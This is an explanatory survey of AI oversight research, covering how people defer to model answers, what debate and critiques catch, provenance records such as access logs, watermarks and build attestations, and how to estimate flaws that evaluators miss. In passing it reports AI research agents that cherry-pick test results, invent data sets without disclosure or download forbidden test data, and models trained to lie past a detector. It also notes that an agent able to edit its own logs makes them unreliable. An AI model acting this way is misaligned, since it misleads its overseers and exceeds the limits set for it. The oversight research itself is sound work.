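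When a debater chose its own answer and an opponent challenged it, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but a little worse at accepting a right one. Overall accuracy can hide the improvement in catching errors. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. When it is the only adviser, a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 10% of its wrong ones. In a debate, the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 86.5% to 84.2%, although the judge catches five times as many errors.

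People can also look like good overseers without checking anything. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people chatting with an unreliable model did much better than either the model or the people alone, and they took this as an encouraging sign for scalable oversight.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. Questioning the model therefore does not seem to have exposed its errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

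That strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose a test has four options per question and a person knows 30% of the answers. Guessing the rest gives them 47.5%. A model that gets 60% right on every kind of question would bring them to

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%

People would have caught none of the model's errors on the questions they didn't know. Once the model knows everything the person knows, their combined score is no better than the model's alone.

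The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions may simply take longer to discuss. Recchia and colleagues claim only that it may explain some of the gain. They found no such pattern in the study's other task, which was to answer questions about long stories. People had only five minutes for that task, so they could rarely know the answer themselves.

### Two experiments on deference

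To make this strategy useless, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer. In their preliminary experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After guessing, participants could question GPT-3.5 about the answer.

The model alone scored 75%. People who chatted with it scored 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. A second group first read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, which is not clearly different from the model's score.

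*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports how people did on questions the model had answered wrongly beforehand. Each participant got one such question, and only 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, fewer than the 96 expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Participants who had read arguments for both options did better on these questions, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

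In the main experiment, which gave people more time and a way to check answers, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Surgery replaced general medicine as a topic. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI.

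Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". According to GPT-4's reasoning, one option used the word for crying and the other used the word for screaming, and the suggestions included looking up both words.

| Group | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
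| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with suggestions | 73% |
| Online research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

The suggestions made no significant difference overall. They made people slightly less accurate in the first wave of the experiment, but the difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers added a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Ten people who did the research without AI scored as well on average, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled people towards GPT-4's own score, which helped the worst researchers and held back the best, but this is a guess because the comparison group had only ten people.

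### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided," one wrote about a legal question.

Finding no contradiction is a reason to trust an answer only if the search would probably have turned up a contradiction had there been one. Let *r* be the chance that it would, and suppose that searches never seem to contradict a right answer. After a search that finds nothing,

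new odds that the answer is right = old odds ÷ (1 − *r*)

GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so the odds that an answer was right were 3 to 1 before the search. If the search had a 10% chance of exposing an error, finding nothing should raise confidence only from 75% to 77%. If it had a 50% chance, confidence should rise to 86%. To be 95% sure, a person would need to find nothing in a search that exposes 84% of errors.

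People in the experiment had nothing like that. Experts who examined the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People's confidence in wrong answers rose after they searched. It would have fallen on average if they had weighed the results correctly, because some searches would have exposed the error. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. People may have become surer of the whole answer each time they confirmed any part of it. But GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and since it learned from the web, the pages that caused its errors may also have misled people.

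Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested only simple kinds of help, on questions with two options, and did not try a debate with several rounds. The suggestions were mediocre, some participants may have been unmotivated, and experts might be less easily swayed. Still, they knew of no published experiment in which any method had helped people more than consulting a leading model that chooses its own answers.

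### Evidence or another opinion

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who used an AI assistant to check facts in AI outputs. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust in it was closer to what was warranted.

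A comment counts as evidence if the evaluator can confirm it without trusting the critic. The same flaw can prompt either kind of comment:

| Flaw | The evaluator can check | The evaluator has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-copy | The name of the earlier paper, with the matching passages | "This method is not new" |
| Fabricated citation | The article that actually appears on the cited pages | "This paper does not seem to exist" |
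| Unsafe code | An input, such as `/etc/passwd`, that makes it fail | "The file handling looks insecure" |

Comments of the second kind can still be useful as warnings, like the instruction in Braz and colleagues' experiment to look for security problems. But a warning helps much less if the evaluator doesn't know what to look for.

When an AI critic finds nothing wrong, the evaluator has no criticism to check. A developer who treats this as approval will accept every flaw the critic missed.

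People can also get a check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses conversations in which a person tests an AI system's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a properly done check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check wrong. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim gets past one check at most 30% of the time, and past three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But the checks are not independent if the same missing knowledge makes all three fail. For example, asking an AI system three questions about a paper's originality won't help much if neither the person nor the system has heard of the source.

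## What can records of origin show that the output itself cannot?

If an AI system kept a list of the papers it opened, an evaluator could use that list to find the source of a near-copy, even if they had never heard of the source. Such a list is a provenance signal, meaning recorded or recoverable evidence of where an output or its parts came from.

Software has to create some evidence of an output's origin while the system is working. It can log the documents the system opens, link each quotation to its passage, put a watermark in a text, or sign a record of how a program was built. An evaluator can recover other evidence afterwards by comparing the output with the model's training data or with public code. Recording can capture steps that leave no trace in the output, but someone has to set it up in advance. Comparison doesn't require this setup, but it finds only sources that the output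 still resembles.

### What a log of opened documents adds

An AI research system usually gets its papers through ordinary software that runs the search, fetches the text and passes it to the model. That software can log every document it delivers. Because the log doesn't rely on the model to report its sources, it avoids the dilemma Christiano saw in rewarding a model for listing them.

If the system opened a near-copy's source while working, the log lists it, so the evaluator can check a few papers instead of searching millions. Suppose the log contains the source of half of all near-copies, and the evaluator searches for the rest. At GPT-4o's detection rates in Gupta and Pruthi's test (89.0% with the source, 68.5% with a search), the catch rate would be

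0.5 × 89.0% + 0.5 × 68.5% ≈ 79%

A short list also limits false alarms. Suppose an evaluator has a 1% chance of mistaking an original idea for a copy of any given paper. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 8% if the evaluator compared the idea with 8 papers, and about 63% with 100.

The log doesn't show what the model memorised in training. The AI Scientist's 20 rounds of searches missed the paper that DualDiff matches, so a log of those searches would not have listed it. The system may have reproduced the method from its training data or arrived at it independently. If raters penalised only copies of logged papers, training would favour copying from memory, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

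Logs can also expose flaws in how a system carried out its research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. When choosing which experiments to report, both systems favoured those that did well on the test data, which makes a method look better than it is. Both also sometimes made up their own data sets, or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. A language model looking for such problems was right 51% of the time when it read only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code for AI-generated research.

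Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, found a larger improvement with a research system they had designed to be audited. They took 50 claims the system had made about classifying stars and exaggerated the results in 25. An AI auditor looked for the altered claims. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of altered claims it found, was 0.965 with the system's records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the alterations.

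Audits can still miss errors when records are badly organised. Three of six audits of another system's files missed that a data coverage figure had risen from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. The four who had the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The four who also had the records, and an AI agent to search them, found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the records from that of the AI agent. An audit agent also used the records to find a flaw that nobody had planted. The research system had downloaded test data it had been instructed to avoid, and the agent identified the round of work in which this happened.

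Keeping records does not guarantee that the final report agrees with them. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research system that connects its literature review, experiments and reporting. In the paper's audit, 3.6–16.7% of the system's claims still had an unresolved mismatch with their sources, code or experiments, though three comparison systems did worse.

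### Which of the opened papers shaped the idea?

A log shows which papers a model received, but not which ones it used. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues tried to measure the difference in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (October 2026). They had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, write 45,000 machine-learning research ideas. For most of these, the model first read the titles and abstracts of eight papers.

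The papers clearly had an effect. Ideas that a model wrote from the same eight papers were 5.6–17.9% less varied than ideas it wrote without any. To find out which papers mattered most, the researchers removed one at a time and had the model reread the same finished idea:

influence of a paper = average change in the model's next-word probabilities when that paper is missing

They calculated this separately for each idea's motivation, central contribution, method and testing plan. In 79.3% of ideas on the five topics they examined this way, one or two papers had the most influence on all four parts. An evaluator with a log of eight papers could therefore start with one or two of them.

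The measure has problems, though. The first paper in the model's input received 21.7–34.5% of the total influence, depending on the model, even when the researchers shuffled the order. An equal share would be 12.5%. Models may really rely more on the first paper, or the method may overestimate its influence. The scores also correlated only moderately with human judgements (0.454), although the human raters agreed with each other even less (0.360).

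Removing one paper may also change little if another of the eight describes the same method, or if the model already knows the paper from training. The researchers made such prior knowledge less likely in their main comparison by pairing models from 2025 with papers from 2026. They caution that the scores do not establish an idea's scientific origin.

The study also tested whether models report their own sources accurately. When a model named the papers behind each part of an idea, its list included the most influential paper 77.58% of the time. But its list for a different idea written from the same eight papers also included that paper 52.97% of the time, so much of the agreement came from naming the same papers repeatedly. Asking the model for sources while it was writing did no better.

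In one case the model GLM-4 proposed a method based on "Indra representations". The paper describing them had 82.73% of the influence, but GLM-4 left it out and listed three papers that together had 10.25%. An evaluator who relied on that list would have missed the obvious source, which a log kept by the surrounding software would have included.

### Quotations linked to their passages

A linked quotation records where the quoted words appear in a document. Software can confirm that the words match the document, as it did in the debate experiments, and the evaluator can open the passage and read the text around it.

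Linked quotations are most useful for spotting unsupported citations. Reading 39 linked passages at a minute each would take 39 minutes, compared with an estimated six and a half hours for the full sources. The evaluator still has to decide whether each passage supports the claim, and may need to read further to see whether the author later qualifies it. Linked quotations do little to expose a near-copy, because a system that rewords a paper can do so without quoting it.

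A link added after the answer is finished may not show where the answer came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature of Google's Gemini app that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search. Those pages can help a reader judge whether the answer is true, but the model may never have seen them.

### Searching the training data

OLMoTrace itself looks for an answer's wording in the model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made it for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these, that means searching 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

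1. Starting from each word of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that appears word for word in the training data. It discards runs that continue past the end of a sentence and runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs. To find them, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long runs of rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
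3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the whole question and answer, and highlights the most relevant ones most brightly.

The search is fast because Ai2 has already indexed the training data, listing every position in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the tool can repeatedly halve this list, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

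The tool also needs only one lookup to find the longest match starting at a given word. It looks up the entire rest of the answer from that word. This text is almost never in the data, but one of the two entries next to where it would belong must begin with the longest match. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps, which account for most of the computing, took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

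One OLMo answer contained the phrase "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found those words in the training data, and a user could follow a link to the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. Other matches can be less informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a biography of Celine Dion, where one match is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". Many pages about the singer could contain those words.

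Liu and colleagues warn that a match with a training document doesn't show that the document caused the model's wording or supports the answer. A false statement on ten websites matches just as well as a true one. But a match can help explain an error. For example, if a model's training data were open, a search could show whether the data contained the invented "Neuralrgb-d" citation, which Ansari suspects a model learned from another paper.

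Exact matching is a poor way to find near-copies. Given a reworded proposal like "Semantic Resonance", OLMoTrace would probably match stock phrases and miss the paper the proposal copied.

Outsiders also can't search the training data of most leading developers, who keep it secret. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. A company could therefore run the search itself and show users only the matching extracts. Users would have to trust that the search was complete, and even short extracts might expose private or copyrighted text.

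### Matching code

Renaming a variable breaks an exact match between two pieces of code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two looser methods. A model first converts the code into a list of numbers and retrieves the 100 most similar pieces from a database. The system then ranks these by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from small overlapping stretches of text. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints near it, so the rest still match.

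The combined method was tested on code fragments in which some of the recurring names had been replaced with random strings. In a search of 100,000 pieces of code, it ranked the true source up to 5.4% better than fingerprints alone for fragments of at least 60 tokens. It should also stay fast on much larger collections, where comparing fingerprints with every file would take too long. But real training sets contain billions of files, which makes the true source harder to find.

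Gurioli and colleagues left out code that had been more thoroughly rewritten, because it might be a version of one source or a generalisation from many. A search for the origin of such code may have no single right answer. They also stress that similarity to existing code does not prove that the model memorised that code, or that using the output is plagiarism.

Copilot, the coding assistant from the code-hosting site GitHub, checks its suggestions for matches with public code. According to GitHub, it compares about 150 characters of code with an index of all the site's public repositories. Users can see the matching files and their licence, and can also block matching suggestions. GitHub allows only 10–20 milliseconds for the search, to avoid slowing down the programmer. When Copilot works as an agent, it records matches in the session log.

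Fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match code in GitHub's index of public repositories, though GitHub (2023) noted that matches are more common in some uses than in others. Copilot may borrow code more often than that, because the index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

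A match would not reveal a security flaw either. If Copilot copied the unsafe download function from a public project, the programmer would learn the project's name and licence, but not that the function is unsafe.

### Watermarks and signed media

A text watermark shows that a particular company's model probably wrote a text. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains that Google's SynthID-Text uses a secret key to influence the model's choice between equally likely words. Someone with the key can check whether the text contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce.

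In a simplified version, the key favours half of the options at each choice, and the model picks a favoured one 60% of the time instead of 50%. After *n* choices, the excess over chance, measured in standard deviations, is on average

0.1*n* ÷ (0.5√*n*) = 0.2√*n*

The excess is one standard deviation after 25 choices, which often happens by chance, but it grows to four standard deviations after 400, which almost never happens by chance. Short texts are therefore hard to identify, as are texts that leave the model little choice of words, such as reference lists. Thorough rewording can also remove the watermark.

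Watermarking is spreading partly because of European law. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has required even generative AI systems that were on the market before August to mark their output in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

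Outsiders can find it hard to tell which texts carry a watermark. In the developer-forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a reply corrected an earlier statement and confirmed that text from the API does carry one.

Images, video and audio are easier to check because anyone can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether it carries Google's watermark, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026)).

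C2PA, an industry standard used mainly for pictures, video and sound, relies on signed records. A camera or image generator attaches a statement of how it made the file and a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both. Editing software can add further signed entries. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a screenshot of the picture doesn't carry the record, and a valid record from a camera doesn't show whether the scene was staged.

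Watermarks and C2PA records might help evaluators decide what to check first. For example, a journal could check references more closely in watermarked papers, since Zhao and colleagues linked signs of AI use to invented references. But neither a watermark nor a C2PA record identifies the earlier work behind a near-copy.

### Accurate records of a compromised build

Software projects can publish a signed record of the source code and build process behind each release. The main standard for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose *Build* page sets out three levels of protection.

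| Level | What it requires | What forging the record takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | A hardened service that keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key out of their reach | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

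In May 2026, attackers got their own code to run inside the build process of TanStack, a family of packages for web developers, and published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), every release carried a valid record that correctly named the repository and build process it came from.

Several reports described the packages as meeting level 3. SLSA replied that the build service met only level 2, and that a true level 3 service would have prevented this attack. Even level 3 shows only that the service faithfully built the package from its source code, which may itself be harmful. Other records could have revealed the attack sooner. The build runs that published the malicious packages had all ended in failure, and an alert for failed runs that publish packages would have exposed the problem within minutes.

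AI logs need the same separation between the recorder and the process it records. If a coding agent can edit its own log files, the log is not much more reliable than a list of sources the agent wrote itself.

Build records help less when a model invents a package name and an attacker then publishes a package under it. For an established package, a user can check that the record lists the project's usual repository. An invented package has no usual repository, so the attacker can publish it with a valid record that lists their own.

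### What a missing record shows

Many honest packages have no signed build record. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found one on any release for only 43% of sampled packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 40% in PyPI, the main Python one. How much a missing record should raise suspicion depends on how often sound packages lack one:

new odds that a package is malicious = old odds × (share of malicious packages without a record ÷ share of sound packages without a record)

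If 57% of sound packages have no record, a missing record can raise the odds that a package is unsound by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75. If only 1% of sound packages had no record, a missing one could raise those odds up to a hundredfold. A missing log should therefore count much more against a research system that almost always keeps one than against a system that seldom does.

A sharper test compares a package with its own past releases. The installation tool pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of origin. When Santos-Grueiro tried the rule on the latest versions of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, it blocked 16 of them. In 14 cases the cause was a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

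The rule also can't flag an attack on a package that never had such evidence, and only 17.5% of attacked packages had any. In reconstructed attacks, it flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding the missing evidence. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 without any record of origin.

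## How can anyone count the flaws that no evaluator saw?

Suppose evaluators report 20 flaws in a batch of outputs. If they catch 80% of flaws, the batch contained 25 and they missed 5. If they catch 10%, it contained 200 and they missed 180. The count is 20 in both cases, so anyone who wants to know how many flaws remain also has to estimate the catch rate.

### Planting known flaws

One way to measure the catch rate is to put known flaws into some outputs, without telling the evaluators where, and count how many they catch. If natural flaws are equally easy to catch, then

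estimated total = natural flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws caught

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. It also caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 mistakes in the 60 papers, so the checker missed about 175. With only 90 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could easily be from 50% to 70%, which would put the total between about 375 and 525.

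Planted flaws are often easier to catch than natural ones, and then the estimate of missed flaws is too low. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs. Three of these programs also had 50 previously reported natural security bugs between them. In those three programs, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs (76%) and none of the natural ones. A developer who trusted 76% as the catch rate for natural bugs would have concluded that there were none. The planted bugs tended to be in code that the programs run routinely, where fuzzers spend most of their time.

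The same seems to be true of mistakes in research papers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had AI models plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers. Every AI review system they tested did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the sentences around them, which may have made some of them easier to spot. For CriticGPT, OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by asking contractors to keep only inserted bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed.

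The planted flaws also have to be ones that show only against a reference the evaluator lacks. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the experimenters changed a "2.25× speed-up" in a paper to 2.5× and left the correct figure in the results. A reviewer can catch that without any outside reference, so a high catch rate would be little evidence of how well reviewers catch near-copies or invented citations. To measure that, experimenters have to plant copies, like the ones Gupta and Pruthi used, or invented citations. Someone must have the reference to plant such a flaw, so this method can't measure how often evaluators miss a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

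The result also depends on what counts as a catch. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. The reviewers therefore appear to have caught most of the damaged papers if judged by their comments, but almost none if judged by their scores. If the scores were used as training rewards, they would do little to train a model to get its numbers right.

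### Testing a weaker evaluator against a better-informed one

In a sandwiching experiment, the AI system knows more than the evaluators but less than a group of experts. The evaluators judge the system's work with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the experts' answers show how often the evaluators were right. For example, people who know little French could judge French translations with the help of an AI critic, and bilingual people could then check their judgments. Recchia and colleagues trace the idea to Ajeya Cotra (2021).

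This works only if the experts are right. It assumes, too, that help which closes the gap between novices and experts would also work when the AI system knows more than the experts.

Such experiments need examples whose flaws experts have already identified, and Recchia and colleagues built the FindTheFlaws datasets to supply them. The five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. They contain correct and flawed solutions, and most of the flawed ones come with an expert's explanation of the error. The researchers tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 could tell that a solution was flawed and identify the error. The table shows how often the best model identified the error, next to a comparison score.

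| Material | Best model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Graduate-level science questions | 69.1% | 78.5% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |
| Problems that apply theorems | 87.4% | 90.5% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 86.6% | 86.7% | One expert |
| Arguments about Python programs | 76.8% | 59.6% | Human experts |
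| Python arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% | Human experts |

With the correct solution, o3 could find some errors in the science questions that models had missed. That fits the idea that a reference exposes flaws a capable reader would otherwise miss, although the gap is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

Counting correct verdicts isn't enough, because an evaluator can reject a flawed output over a harmless oddity and never see the real flaw. The arguments in the last row reach the right conclusion about whether a program works, but for the wrong reasons, and both people and models usually failed to say what was wrong. GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling whether a science solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error.

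The clinician's low score shows the risk of relying on a single expert for the truth. The medical answers in FindTheFlaws come from several clinicians, who could correct each other.

An evaluator with enough skill and subject knowledge can find most of these flaws. To study near-copies, researchers could run the same experiment but give the source to one group and hide it from another, much as Kenton and colleagues did with articles in their debate experiments. Recchia and colleagues point out that many of the flaws in their study are artificial, and that a deceptive model might make different ones.

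### Waiting for people who hold the reference

Some flaws are found later, when an output reaches someone who has the reference knowledge. For example, a researcher recognises their own method in an AI-written paper, or a company finds that someone has broken into its server. Reports from these people can reveal flaws that nobody thought to plant, but someone with the relevant knowledge has to see the output, notice the flaw and report it.

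Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied whether users notice problems that AI judges overlook. They had a model plant four kinds of flaw in answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive users becomes `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes everyone. They also collected 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer.

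Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it. For the planted flaws, the feedback was simulated and explained how to fix the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge should always prefer the revision with feedback.

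| Flaws | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback improved the answer every time, but the judge often failed to prefer the improved answer. Gemini 3 Flash also judged less accurately on problems it couldn't fix without feedback (72.2% correct) than on those it could (87.7%). A model that can't fix a flaw without feedback probably also has trouble recognising the fix, though some of these problems may simply be harder.

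The paper's title is an overstatement, at least for the planted flaws. When the flaw was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the sound one more than 96% of the time. It seems to have missed the flaw when the revisions also differed in style and layout. The 34% figure for real complaints is also uncertain. The judge could call a tie, which counted as a mistake, so guessing would not necessarily score 50%. And the model that decided whether each revision had fixed the complaint agreed only weakly with a human check.

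Complaints are not a direct count of flaws either. The researchers' filter classified only 48% of them as applying to other users too. The rest were personal preferences, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then wanting it to be vegan. Users also report only what they notice. Someone who runs `DELETE FROM users` will soon notice the problem, but a user who installs the unsafe download function may not know about the flaw until an attacker exploits it.

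Because reports of flaws arrive late, recent outputs tend to look better than old ones. If a third of reports usually arrive within a year, 12 reports about outputs from a year ago suggest that there will eventually be about 36. This correction assumes that people will keep finding flaws at the same pace as in the past, and it leaves out flaws that no one ever finds.

### Comparing two checkers

Two checkers working separately can estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second checker found half of the first one's 40 flaws, so it probably catches about half of all flaws. If so, the 30 flaws it found are about half of the total, which makes the total about 60. Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so they both missed about 10.

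Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya, who described it in 1975 for two proofreaders. If the text has *N* errors and the proofreaders catch shares *p* and *q* of them, they find about *pN* and *qN* errors. If they work independently, about *pqN* errors are on both lists. Then

(*pN* × *qN*) ÷ *pqN* = *N*

The calculation doesn't require knowing *p* or *q*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Because the numbers in the example are small, the true total could be from about 50 to 70, even if chance is the only source of error.

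False alarms push the estimate up because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If 10 of the first checker's 40 flaws are not real, the estimate should be 30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to a known problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Someone should therefore confirm each reported flaw before using the formula.

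A more serious problem is that two checkers may have the same blind spots. Suppose there are 100 near-copies, but both checkers search the same index, which contains the sources of only 60. The first finds 40 of those 60, the second finds 30, and they share 20. The estimate is 60, and the results give no sign of the other 40 copies. The estimate would still be 60 if there were 1,000 copies and the index held the sources of 60. The formula can estimate only how many copies the searches missed among those whose sources are in the index.

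Checkers can also make similar mistakes without having exactly the same gaps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often this happens. If the checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the flaws, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose again that there are 60 flaws, and that one checker misses a third of them and the other misses half. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 10 flaws escape both. At ρ = 0.25, about 14 do. But the overlap between their lists also grows, from 20 to about 24, so the two-checker estimate of the total falls from 60 to 51. The estimated number of flaws that escaped both therefore falls from 10 to about 5, although the actual number rose.

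### How similar are the mistakes of AI checkers?

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues gave the same false claims to 15 open-weight models of very different sizes, recorded which claims each model accepted, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that different models tend to fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, current models may be worse than older ones at catching each other's errors.

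Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' 51 shared errors may be reasonable readings.

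*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But the same events will surprise forecasters who know the same things, so these figures probably overstate how much the models share avoidable mistakes.

Choosing a checker from another company may not stop both models from accepting the same false claims. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another comparison, that share rose slightly. Accuracy mattered more, since a model's lower accuracy can easily cancel out the benefit of using a different family.

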